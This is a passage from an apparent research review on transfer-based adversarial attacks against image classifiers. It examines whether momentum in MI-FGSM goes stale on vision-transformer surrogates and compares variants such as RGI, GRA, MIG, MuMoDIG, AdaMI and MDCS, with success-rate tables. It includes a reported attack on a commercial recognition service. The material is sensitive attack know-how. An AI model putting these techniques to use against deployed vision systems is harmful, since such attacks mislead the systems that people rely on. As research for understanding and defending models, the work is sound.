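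The three settings also use different amounts of the perturbation budget. This complicates any experiment with the decay factor, since larger perturbations may transfer better simply because they are larger.

### Why attention might make it worse

A gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes at one image. If the network were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and would never go out of date. In a nonlinear network, how fast the gradient goes out of date depends on how quickly the network's local behaviour changes as the image changes.

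On the backward pass through a ViT's attention layers, part of the gradient flows to each token in proportion to the attention weight that other tokens gave it. The network computes these weights from queries and keys that depend on the image, so the weights change as the attack alters the pixels.

If the class token attends to two patches in one head, and the first patch's score exceeds the second's by 2, the softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the perturbation reverses that difference, the weights swap. An earlier gradient would then have been computed when the first patch supplied most of the output, which it no longer does. Such changes could compound over 12 blocks, since each block's attention depends on tokens that earlier blocks have altered.

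A CNN has no such table, because its convolution weights stay the same for every image. Its gradients still change with the image, though. Most CNNs use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input, so a small change to the image can switch a unit's gradient on or off. The two architectures differ in how their gradients change, and which changes faster is an empirical question. Some features of a ViT could slow the change. Residual connections carry part of the gradient around the attention, and when one attention score is far above the others, the softmax hardly responds to small changes.

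To support the hypothesis, someone would have to show that attention weights shift substantially within a budget of 16/255, that this shift changes the gradient's direction faster than on a CNN, and that the newer direction fools other models better. None of this seems to have been measured directly.

### What the available measurements show

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from CNNs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced GI-MI in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*. They computed the cosine similarity between gradients from different steps of an attack, before any accumulation into momentum, and found it was close to zero. The gradient directions at different steps were therefore nearly unrelated, and they attribute I-FGSM's overfitting to this randomness.

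If gradients on a CNN already have so little in common, momentum on a CNN often differs in sign from the current gradient. For ten unrelated gradients of equal size, the cosine between their sum and the newest one is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. If the values are normally distributed, the two would have opposite signs at about 40% of pixels. Yet momentum roughly doubles transfer from these networks, so differing from the current gradient can't be harmful in itself.

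Wang and colleagues also report that the early steps of an attack agree less with the rest than the late steps do. The similarity between the first and third steps was nearly 0.3 lower than between the eighth and tenth. They infer that the momentum has not yet converged in the early steps, which makes those steps inaccurate. But unrelated gradients of equal size would produce almost the same gap. The cosine between their running sums after $a$ and $b$ steps is $\sqrt{a/b}$, which is 0.58 for steps one and three and 0.89 for steps eight and ten, a difference of 0.32. If the reported similarity refers to accumulated momentum, as it seems to, the gap doesn't show that early gradients are worse than late ones.

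GI-MI is based on nearly the opposite diagnosis from staleness, that momentum has too little history at the start. Its trial steps add five gradients to that history, which lowers the newest gradient's share of the momentum at step ten from 10% to under 7%. Transfer between the four ordinary CNNs tested still rose by 9 to 15 points.

The evidence for ViTs is only indirect. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why several methods of training models to resist attacks worked less well on ViT-B/16 than on CNNs. Using CIFAR-10, they calculated the average size of the input gradient in each batch of images, then divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. The result was 0.345 for ViT-B/16, 0.247 for ResNet-18 and 0.268 for DenseNet-121. They attribute the ViT's higher figure to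 self-attention, which lets a change in one patch affect all the others.

This would be consistent with unstable ViT gradients, but it measures variation across batches of different images, while staleness concerns how the gradient for one image changes over the steps of an attack. It also measures the gradients' size rather than their direction, and MI-FGSM removes differences in overall size when it normalises each gradient. The ViT could have the most variable gradient sizes of the three networks and still have the steadiest directions. Wei and colleagues also found less stable directions on the ViT in a related quantity, the input change to which the model's predicted probabilities are most sensitive. This is more relevant, but it isn't the gradient that MI-FGSM accumulates, and they didn't track it through a transfer attack.

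### The freshest gradients transfer worst

Outdated directions are probably not the main problem, because I-FGSM uses only the newest gradient and transfers worst. Wang and colleagues noted that the momentum methods they compared all combine gradients from different points and all transfer better than I-FGSM. This led them to develop EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients over even more points.

Momentum also helps on a ViT. *Bag of Tricks* (Zhang et al.) reports that with a ViT surrogate, the average success rate rose from 45.6% for I-FGSM to 66.2% for MI-FGSM, a gain of about 21 points. With DenseNet-121, a CNN, it rose from 61.4% to 79.6%, a gain of about 18. It is unclear whether these averages include the surrogate itself, but either way they give no sign that keeping old gradients works less well on the ViT.

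FGSM amounts to an iterated attack that never updates its direction. In the experiments by Naseer and colleagues described earlier, it still transferred better to the four CNNs than PGD, which follows only the newest gradient. The gap was about 15 points with DeiT-T as the surrogate and 5 with DeiT-B. MI-FGSM did better than either attack. FGSM also has the advantage of moving every pixel by the full budget, so its lead over PGD may not come from its outdated direction alone.

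A simple model suggests why. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared part, which would also raise the loss of other networks, and a surrogate-specific part that changes at random from step to step. Over $n$ steps, the sum of the shared parts grows in proportion to $n$, while the surrogate-specific parts partly cancel and their sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. If the cosine between any two gradients is only 0.05, a single gradient has a cosine of 0.22 with the shared direction, and the sum of ten gradients has a cosine of 0.59 with it.

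In this model, forgetting has a cost. A lower decay factor removes outdated information, but it also leaves fewer gradients to average out the private part. Staleness becomes a problem only if the shared part itself turns during the attack. The best decay factor balances the two effects, and a ViT whose shared direction turned quickly would need one below 1. (Averaging can't remove a private part that stays the same throughout the attack, so old gradients may help and the perturbation may still overfit.)

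The objection therefore has limits. I-FGSM's failure shows that an attack should remember something, but not that it should remember everything.

### Varying the decay factor and the number of steps

Dong and colleagues varied the decay factor from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 on Inception v3, a CNN, and found that success on the other networks peaked at around 1.0. Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks over the same range in steps of 0.2 on VGG-16, also a CNN, and found that 1.0 or 1.2 was best for most of them.

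At the bottom of these ranges, a decay factor of 0 makes the attack identical to I-FGSM. At 2, over ten steps, the first gradient has slightly more weight than the other nine combined, so the attack is close to FGSM split into ten steps. The best results come from values between these two, well above 0. When Zhang and colleagues tuned MI-FGSM on VGG-16 to attack Google's image recognition service, they chose five steps and a decay factor of 1.2, which gives the oldest gradient about twice the weight of the newest.

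They tested the decay factor and the number of steps only on VGG-16, although their appendices repeat other experiments with ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and ViT as surrogates. The missing ViT test is important because the staleness hypothesis predicts that the best decay factor is clearly below 1 on a ViT but still 1.0 on a CNN.

In another experiment, they kept ten steps but made the early ones larger. With an exponential schedule, the first three steps use 95% of the budget and the last five do almost nothing. This raised MI-FGSM's average on VGG-16 from 55.6% to 59.9%, so the attack improved when its latest gradients had almost no effect. But the gain on ResNet-18 was under one point, and the same schedule made some other attacks worse.

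The other experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, did include a ViT. They computed the gradients on a separate copy of the image, which started from random noise and in most versions moved slowly at first, and then applied them to the real adversarial image. These gradients never belong to the current image, so if stale gradients are harmful, these should work poorly. With the ViT as surrogate, they instead raised I-FGSM from 45.6% to as much as 65.7%, almost the level of MI-FGSM, and MI-FGSM from 66.2% to as much as 72.3%. Part of the gain may come from averaging over several copies, as some tests did, though on VGG-16 a single copy raised I-FGSM from 36.1% to 50.6%.

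They conclude that gradients close to the original image are especially valuable for transfer. If so, early gradients are useful because they are computed there, and an attack that discarded them sooner would lose its most useful information.

Running an attack for more steps can also reduce how well it transfers. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked Inception v3 from ResNet-50 in *The Power of Decaying Steps* and found that I-FGSM's success peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with twenty. MI-FGSM's success also fell as the number of steps grew, though it was steadier. On VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues found that most momentum attacks improved at first with more steps. GI-MI peaked at five steps and then declined, while VMI-FGSM kept improving up to twenty.

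Staleness doesn't readily explain a decline in MI-FGSM. With a decay factor of 1, the first half of the path supplies half the weight whether the attack takes ten steps or twenty. Tao and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the sign function. For pixel $i$ with momentum $m_i$,

$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|m_i|}\, m_i$$

so a sign step is an ordinary step along the momentum with a step size of $\alpha/|m_i|$. Optimisers normally shrink their steps as they approach a maximum, where the gradient gets smaller. Here a smaller $|m_i|$ makes the effective step size larger, and the pixel can overshoot back and forth without settling.

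Their remedy keeps almost all of the old momentum but never lets a pixel's effective step size grow. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised MI-FGSM's success from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16 and from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception v3, but only from 12.5% to 13.4% on ViT-B/16. They also multiplied the base step size by a factor of between 2 and 4, so the decaying steps may not account for the whole gain. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, by some of the same researchers, also traces the instability to the sign function. It scales each step by past momentum instead, with smaller gains of one to four points from ResNet-34.

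Tao and colleagues also varied the number of steps with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. They report that their method transferred better than MI-FGSM and was more stable on both surrogates. Few studies test step count on a ViT, but the decay factor in this test stayed close to 1. The results show that step size matters on a ViT too, but they don't establish whether momentum goes stale.

### How to separate staleness from overfitting

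The easiest test would be to repeat the decay-factor experiment on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 with the same images and targets. To keep differences in perturbation size from affecting the result, the experimenter could end each attack by moving every pixel to the edge of the perturbation budget in the direction it had already moved. The perturbations from different settings would then differ only in their signs.

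A best decay factor below 1 on the ViT alone would favour staleness, but it wouldn't show why the old gradients had become less useful. For that, a researcher could save the gradient from every step of MI-FGSM and test each one at the final image. To first order, a small step of size $\alpha$ along the signs of a saved gradient $d_i$ changes a model's loss by

$$\Delta J \approx \alpha \sum_j \mathrm{sign}(d_{i,j})\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j}$$

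where $j$ runs over the pixel values and the derivatives come from the model under test. A real attacker couldn't compute this for the target, but a researcher who has all the models can.

The newest gradient should raise the surrogate's loss most, almost by definition, but the two explanations predict different results on other models. If momentum is stale, the newest gradient should also raise those models' loss most, and gradients should become less useful as they age, faster on the ViT than on the CNN. If the newest gradients are more overfitted to the surrogate, they should lose their advantage on other models, and early gradients should do as well or better.

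An experiment could test whether old gradients hurt transfer by changing their age but not their number. One version of the attack would use the usual sum of past gradients. The other would replace them at each step with an equal number of gradients computed at random points close to the current image. If the second version transferred better, and the gain was larger on the ViT than on the CNN, old gradients would be part of the ViT's problem. If it did no better, a remedy would have to do something other than discount old gradients faster.

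## Does changing the momentum rule help?

The attacks in this section change which gradients go into the momentum or how the momentum moves the image, and leave the ViT surrogate unchanged. All of them improve on MI-FGSM when the surrogate is a transformer and the targets are CNNs, but the average gain ranges from less than one point to 30. The large gains come from averaging gradients computed at many points in input space, while rules that only rescale the steps add at most five points.

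### Building up momentum before the attack

MI-FGSM starts with no momentum, so its first step follows a single gradient. GI-MI, described earlier, first builds some up in five trial steps. In *Bag of Tricks*, Zhang and colleagues argue that one trial run covers too little ground, because the loss has many local maxima near a clean image. Their alternative, random global initialisation (RGI), starts $N$ copies of the image at random points within the budget and runs MI-FGSM on each for $T'$ steps. The attack then begins from the clean image with the average of the final momenta:

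$$g_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,T'}$$

They used five copies and tested four surrogates. The figures below are MI-FGSM's success rates, in percent, averaged over mostly CNN targets.

| Surrogate | No initial momentum | One trial run (GI-MI) | Random starts (RGI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 62.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.7 | 84.9 | 88.8 |
| ViT | 66.2 | 72.2 | 75.3 |

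The gains are almost the same on all four, at 5 to 6 points for one trial run and 8 to 9 for random starts. Another table in the same appendix lists GI-MI on the ViT at 70.6%, so differences of a point or two mean little. RGI also improved the stronger attacks on the ViT, raising EMI-FGSM from 72.4% to 83.4% and VMI-FGSM from 73.1% to 80.4%.

This doesn't fit the staleness hypothesis well. The initial momentum consists of gradients computed before the attack begins, at points the adversarial image may never reach. If old gradients were especially harmful on a ViT, adding more of them should help less there than on a CNN.

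Initialisation also takes little computation. GI-MI computes 15 gradients in a ten-step attack. With the ViT surrogate, it scores 72.2%, about the same as EMI-FGSM, which computes 110 gradients, and VMI-FGSM, which computes 210. On VGG-16, those two attacks score well above GI-MI, at 65.0% and 69.5%. Zhang and colleagues put the overhead of RGI at about 50%. That figure makes sense as running time if the five copies run in parallel for five steps each, but the attack would then compute 35 gradients in total.

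### Averaging over neighbouring images

The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA), from 2023, builds on MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM and tries to correct two faults, one of which is that the gradient at a single image may represent its surroundings poorly. GRA therefore samples several nearby images and compares their gradients with the current image's, using a dot product like the one in attention. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the attack uses this measure of relevance to adjust its direction.

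The other fault is that a pixel's update may change sign from one step to the next, so that the pixel moves back and forth without getting anywhere. GRA keeps a multiplier for each pixel, called the decay indicator, and lowers it when the sign flips. In outline, the update becomes

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha\, M_t \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

where $M_t$ holds the multipliers and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

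Tao and colleagues found that GRA perturbations made on ViT-B/16 fooled four CNNs 72.2% of the time on average (ResNet-50 66.8%, VGG-16 76.1%, MobileNet-v2 74.3% and Inception-v3 71.4%), compared with 52.8% for MI-FGSM. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GRA averaged 83.6% on the other three CNNs, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives figures within one percentage point of Tao and colleagues' results for each of these targets.

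Neither comparison tests GRA's two parts separately, so the 19-point gain on the ViT could come from the averaging, the decay indicator or both. The results for other step-size rules, below, suggest that most of the gain comes from the averaging.

### Accumulating attributions along a path

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, borrowed a tool from the study of how networks reach their predictions. Integrated gradients assign each pixel a share of the credit for a prediction. The method draws a straight line from a baseline image $b$, usually all black, to the input $x$, and adds up the gradients along it:

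$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(b + \xi(x-b)\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\xi$$

Here $f$ is the network's probability for the true class. Their attack, Momentum Integrated Gradients (MIG), approximates the integral with 20 points and uses the result in place of the ordinary gradient. If $\Delta_t$ is the integrated gradient at the current image, signed so as to lower the true class's probability, then

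$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\Delta_t}{\|\Delta_t\|_1}$$

and the image moves by the sign of $g_{t+1}$ as before.

MIG is meant to correct ordinary gradients' excessive dependence on the individual model. Ma and colleagues observe that different networks' integrated gradients highlight similar regions of an image. They attribute this to "implementation invariance", the property that two networks with identical outputs for every input also have identical integrated gradients. But ordinary input gradients also have this property, since identical functions have identical derivatives, so it can't explain why integrated gradients transfer better.

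A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that MIG with a black baseline is close to MI-FGSM with each gradient averaged over 20 copies of the image at different brightness levels. The 20 points are the image at 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of its brightness. The factor $x_i - b_i$ is never negative and barely changes during the attack, so it has little effect on the signs. Lin and colleagues had already averaged gradients over scaled copies of an image in their 2019 paper on Nesterov momentum.

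Ma and colleagues tested MIG on 5,000 images at the usual budget. These are average success rates, in percent, on three CNNs (DenseNet-201, BiT-ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt):

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | MIG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 49.1 | 69.9 | 20.7 |
| DeiT-S | 52.5 | 77.7 | 25.3 |
| DeiT-B | 51.1 | 81.2 | 30.1 |
| VGG-19 | 48.4 | 85.1 | 36.7 |
| MNASNet | 49.2 | 80.5 | 31.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 48.9 | 87.1 | 38.1 |

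MIG also beat the self-ensemble attack of Naseer and colleagues, which reached 70.3% from DeiT-B in its momentum version. But MIG requires a lot of computation. By default, it takes 25 steps and computes gradients at 20 points in each, for a total of 500 gradients per image.

In their ablation, Ma and colleagues used DeiT-S as the surrogate to attack ViT-L, with and without momentum and integrated gradients. Plain iteration succeeded 52.5% of the time. Adding momentum raised that to 61.5%, adding integrated gradients instead raised it to 62.2%, and adding both raised it to 86.3%. Momentum therefore added 9 points with ordinary gradients and 24 with integrated ones. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, it added 14 and 22. Momentum seems to help more on a transformer when each gradient it accumulates is an average over several inputs.

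They also varied MIG's decay factor between 0 and 5 with DeiT-S as the surrogate, and attack success peaked at 1 on all three targets. This is the closest available experiment to the ViT decay-factor test that the staleness hypothesis calls for, and it doesn't support the idea that forgetting past gradients faster helps. However, it used integrated gradients and only ViT targets, so it doesn't show whether faster forgetting would help MI-FGSM against CNNs.

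MIG's advantage was much smaller in a later comparison. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* tested it with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, half the usual size. Averaged over four CNNs, MIG beat MI-FGSM by 7 points with ViT-S as the surrogate, 12 with Visformer-S and 7 with Swin-T. EMI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 10, 12 and 6 points with the same surrogates. At its original settings, EMI-FGSM needs about half as many gradients per step as MIG.

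### More paths, and more varied ones

In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found two weaknesses in MIG. A single path may cross a region where the network's output curves sharply, and the large gradients there can dominate the sum. Gradients at neighbouring points on the path are also very similar, so averaging them does little to reduce overfitting.

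Simply adding paths from arbitrary baselines cut white-box success from 100% to 18.6% with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. This happened because, when a baseline pixel $b_i$ is brighter than the image pixel $x_i$, the factor $x_i - b_i$ is negative and reverses the gradient's sign, so the attack moves that pixel the wrong way.

Their attack, MuMoDIG, therefore requires every baseline pixel to be no brighter than the corresponding image pixel. To make such a baseline, it sorts the values in each colour channel, splits the sorted list at random places and replaces each value with the minimum of its segment. It also applies random resizing, padding and affine transformations (such as rotation or shear) to vary the paths, and discards any path that breaks the brightness rule. The momentum step is the same as in MIG. With $N_T$ transformed copies plus the original, $N_B$ baselines for each and $N_I$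 points per path, it computes up to $(N_T+1)\,N_B\,N_I$ gradients per step.

In an ablation with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, MIG averaged 50.8% across seven other models and five defences. One path from the new kind of baseline averaged 53.0%, and six paths averaged 56.4%, so six times as many gradients added only 3.4 points. The largest gain came from adding the transformations and discarding the unsuitable paths, which brought the average to 73.9%.

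Ren and colleagues also compared MIG, GRA and MuMoDIG on three small transformers. The table gives averages, in percent, over four CNN targets (ResNet-18, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121).

| Surrogate | MIG | GRA | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiT-T | 54.4 | 74.2 | 84.2 |
| DeiT-T | 51.4 | 67.6 | 83.1 |
| Swin-T | 36.8 | 77.0 | 79.4 |

MuMoDIG leads on CNN targets from all three surrogates, but its lead over GRA is small from Swin-T, where GRA does slightly better when transformers and defended models are included. Much of MuMoDIG's strength probably comes from its transformations. SIA, which applies different transformations to different parts of the image and uses no integrated gradients, came within two or three points of MuMoDIG from PiT-T and DeiT-T.

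### Does it matter that MI-FGSM need not converge?

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation* focuses on a different problem with MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the momentum and so moves a pixel by the same amount at every step. Suppose the surrogate's loss is highest when a pixel is 0.5 units above its current value, and each step is 1.6 units. The pixel overshoots by 1.1, steps back to where it began and can repeat this indefinitely. Momentum may delay the reversal and make the overshoot larger. The paper cites Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), who gave simple convex problems on which sign-based steps never converge.

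AdaMI, the paper's remedy, replaces the sign with a scale based on the recent size of the momentum. After the usual momentum update, it computes for each pixel $i$

$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta\, v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\,(g_{t+1,i})^2$$

and then moves the image by

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = P_{\mathbf{Q}}\left(x_t^{adv} + \alpha_t\, \hat V_{t+1}^{-1/2}\, g_{t+1}\right)$$

The diagonal matrix $\hat V$ holds the values $v_i$, plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, and $P_{\mathbf{Q}}$ clips the result to the allowed range. With $\beta = 0$, each pixel's momentum is divided by its magnitude, which leaves only the sign, so the update reduces to MI-FGSM. With a larger $\beta$, a pixel changes by less when its momentum shrinks. For example, if the momentum has long been steady at 4 and drops to 1, AdaMI with $\beta = 0.5$ changes the pixel by about a third of $\alpha_t$, while MI-FGSM would change it by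 the full $\alpha_t$.

The convergence proof makes strong assumptions:

- The surrogate's loss is concave over the whole set of allowed images, with bounded gradients.
- The decay factor itself shrinks, as $\mu_t = \mu\lambda^{t-1}$ with $\lambda$ below 1, and the step size shrinks as $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$.
- The guarantee applies to the average of all the images along the path, whereas the attack returns the last one.

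The proof's assumption that the loss is concave is the hardest to accept. In a CNN with ReLU activations, the outputs are linear in the pixels within small regions, so the cross-entropy loss is convex inside each of them. The paper argues that the loss can be treated as concave in the allowed region because the region is small and a successful attack raises the loss, but a rise in the loss does not determine its curvature.

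The guarantee is also too loose to be useful for a short attack, because one term of the bound is proportional to $1/\left((1-\lambda)^2\, T\right)$. With $\lambda = 0.999$, as in the experiments, this factor is 100,000 at ten steps.

Non-convergence probably doesn't hurt MI-FGSM much. If the loss is close to linear over the budget, the best perturbation changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, and ten sign steps of a tenth of the budget each reach it exactly. Overshooting can only matter for pixels whose best value lies inside the limit, and even for those, the best value for the surrogate may not be the best for the target.

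The measured gains are correspondingly small. These are success rates at a budget of 8/255, in percent:

| Surrogate | Attack | Surrogate itself | ResNet-34 | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | MI-FGSM | 99.6 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 35.9 |
| ViT-S | AdaMI | 99.8 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 35.4 | 37.6 |
| Visformer-S | MI-FGSM | 87.4 | 32.9 | 32.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Visformer-S | AdaMI | 93.4 | 34.6 | 33.1 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
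| Swin-T | MI-FGSM | 84.0 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 28.9 | 33.7 |
| Swin-T | AdaMI | 84.2 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 31.5 | 34.8 |

On average, AdaMI gained 1.6 points against the CNNs with ViT-S as the surrogate, 1.8 with Visformer-S and 0.6 with Swin-T. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so a one-point difference on any single target could be due to chance. Gains were larger with CNN surrogates, at about 3 points with ResNet-34 and VGG-16 and 5 with Inception-v3.

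In the Visformer-S rows, white-box success rose by 6 points but transfer to CNNs rose by less than 2, which fits the objection that better optimisation is not the same as better transfer. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* acknowledges that the improvement is sometimes marginal, because AdaMI is built to raise the surrogate's loss, while transferability resembles generalisation and also depends on other things.

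The adaptive scale adds almost nothing when the base attack already averages over neighbours. With ViT-S as the surrogate, EMI-FGSM's average on the four CNNs did not change. NCS, a 2024 attack that samples the neighbourhood in search of flat maxima, is the exception, gaining 2.5 points with ViT-S and 5 with Visformer-S. AdaMI adds little running time. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, it took 23.8 seconds, compared with 20.9 for MI-FGSM and 288 for NCS.

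### Steps that can only shrink

Tao and colleagues enforce the decay more directly. Their method, MDCS (monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes), is the remedy mentioned earlier for sign steps that in effect grow as the momentum shrinks. It records the smallest step size that each pixel has had so far and never exceeds it:

$$d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right), \qquad x_{t+1,i}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_{t,i}^{adv} + \alpha_t\, d_{t,i}\, m_{t+1,i}\right\}$$

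Here $m$ is the momentum and $d$ starts at 1. A pixel whose momentum keeps growing takes full steps, as in MI-FGSM. Once the momentum falls below its peak, the steps shrink in proportion.

In the earlier example, a pixel's gradient is +1 for six steps and −1 for the last four. With a decay factor of 1, the momentum falls from 6 to 5, 4, 3 and 2. MI-FGSM takes four more full steps upwards. MDCS takes steps of 5/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 2/6 of the base step, so with the usual base step the pixel would end 13.3/255 above its original value instead of 16/255. MDCS slows down when the gradient reverses, but it still moves the pixel in the old direction.

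The scale of the momentum matters when implementing the method, because starting $d$ at 1 assumes momentum values of around 1 or more. The published algorithm divides the gradient by its L1 norm, which makes a typical component about 1/150,000 in a 224 by 224 image. As a result, $d$ would stay at 1 and the pixels would hardly move. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead fixes this, and would make no difference to MI-FGSM.

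The convergence theorem for MDCS relies on the same concave loss, shrinking decay factor and averaged image as AdaMI's, so the same objections apply. MDCS does better in practice, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and the usual budget. Success rates are in percent.

| Attack from ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.2 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 47.3 |
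| MI-FGSM with MDCS | 45.7 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 53.0 |
| MEF | 75.0 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 78.1 |
| MEF with MDCS | 74.8 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 80.1 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| OPS with MDCS | 93.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

On average, MDCS added 4.9 points to MI-FGSM, 1.7 to MEF (which the AdaMI experiments call NCS) and 2.3 to OPS, which averages gradients over many random transformations and small perturbations of the image. Tao and colleagues say the gain is moderate when the momentum is already stable, as it is in OPS.

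Part of the gain over MI-FGSM may come from the method's larger base step, which pushes more pixels to the edge of the budget. Tao and colleagues varied the step-size multiplier from 0.25 to 10, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. Success rose until the multiplier reached about 2, then levelled off. Running MI-FGSM with the same larger step would show how much of the gain comes from the decay.

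In the stability tests described earlier, MDCS's success rate varied less than MI-FGSM's as the number of steps changed, though Tao and colleagues plotted the ViT-B/16 results without reporting the numbers. They also tracked the loss during attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and found that I-FGSM and MI-FGSM overfitted. So the practical case for MDCS is that an attacker who can't test on the target doesn't have to guess when to stop.

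### Fresher directions, more gradients or more computation?

Tao and colleagues compared most of these rules on the same images. The table gives averages, in percent, over VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3.

| Attack | Gradients per step | From ViT-B/16 | From ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 56.6 | 49.6 |
| MI-FGSM with MDCS | 1 | 61.7 | 56.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| GRA | 1, plus 1 per neighbour | 73.9 | 83.6 |
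| MuMoDIG | up to $(N_T+1)\,N_B\,N_I$ | 76.9 | 83.7 |

Keeping the momentum direction up to date explains little of the gain from changing the momentum rule. MDCS, AdaMI and GRA's decay indicator come closest to correcting for stale momentum, since each changes a pixel less when its gradients start to conflict. Researchers have tested two of the three alone, and these gained at most 5 points from a ViT surrogate. MIG and momentum initialisation both gained more, even though MIG computes 19 of its 20 gradients per step on darkened images and initialisation adds gradients from before the attack.

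The amount of computation can't be the whole explanation either. In the same experiments, EMI-FGSM reached 70.8% from ViT-B/16 with 11 gradients per step, well above VMI-FGSM, which used 21. MuMoDIG's six similar paths added little until Ren and colleagues made the inputs more varied. The differences among the averaged gradients seem to matter most, though no experiment on a ViT surrogate has compared all the methods using the same number of gradients.

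As with EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM earlier, averaging helps attacks from ResNet-50 more than attacks from the ViT. GRA added 34 points to MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 but only 17 from ViT-B/16, and MuMoDIG added 34 and 20. The ViT starts with a higher score than ResNet-50 but ends with a lower one, so its smaller gains aren't due to a limit on how high the score can go. ResNet-50 may have an advantage because the three targets are also CNNs. A ViT's gradients may also share a component across inputs that is specific to that network, which averaging over inputs can't remove.

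## Why do perturbations overfit to a transformer's gradients?

According to the overfitting account, a ViT's gradient has a network-specific part that averaging over inputs can't remove, and this part arises mainly in the attention layers.

Researchers have tested this by running the surrogate as usual, weakening or blocking the gradient at chosen points in the backward pass, and checking whether the resulting perturbation transfers better. Most of these backward-pass edits published between 2021 and 2024 raised MI-FGSM's success on CNNs, by 8 to 43 points depending on the method and the surrogate. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the forward pass instead, in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*.

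It is less clear why they work. The results suggest that gradients passing through many layers are more specific to the surrogate than gradients that bypass those layers. This is also true of ResNets, so attention is at most part of the explanation.

### The routes a gradient can take

Each ViT block adds the attention output to its input, then adds the MLP output to the result. Write $h_\ell$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the tokens after block $\ell$, and $B_{att}$ and $B_{mlp}$ for the matrices of derivatives of the two parts, each with its layer normalisation. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, expand the chain rule for one block into four terms:

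$$h_{\ell-1} = h_\ell\,(I + B_{mlp})(I + B_{att}) = h_\ell + h_\ell B_{att} + h_\ell B_{mlp} + h_\ell B_{mlp} B_{att}$$

Each term corresponds to one route through a block: around both attention and the MLP, through attention only, through the MLP only, or through both. Twelve blocks therefore give $4^{12}$, or about 17 million, routes from the loss back to the image.

The attention route itself divides in two. A head's output is $Av$, and both the attention map $A$ and the values $v$ depend on the incoming tokens, so a small change in the tokens changes the output by

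$$d(Av) = A\,dv + (dA)\,v$$

The term $A\,dv$ is the value route, where the attention weights stay fixed and the values they combine change. The term $(dA)\,v$ is the weight route, where the attention weights change, altering how much each token draws on the others.

An attack can't entirely avoid backpropagating through attention. ViT-B/16 predicts from the class token alone, so the loss has no gradient at the patch tokens output by the last block. Because only attention moves information between tokens, the gradient must pass through it at least once to reach the pixels.

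The six methods edit the gradient as follows. All of them except Virtual Dense Connection leave the residual route as it is.

| Method | Gradient through attention | Gradient through the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Pay No Attention (PNA) | Blocks the weight route, keeps the value route | No change |
| Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) | Shrinks it and deletes extreme tokens | Shrinks it and deletes extreme tokens |
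| Gradient Normalization Scaling (GNS) | Shrinks "mild" channels of the queries, keys and values | No change |
| Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) | Shrinks it, roughly halves extreme tokens, blocks the weight route in deep layers | Shrinks it and roughly halves the largest token |
| Virtual Dense Connection (VDC) | Adds shortcuts from deeper blocks | Adds shortcuts from deeper blocks |
| Skip Gradient Method (SGM) | Multiplies it by a constant below 1 | Multiplies it by the same constant |

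### Treating attention weights as constants

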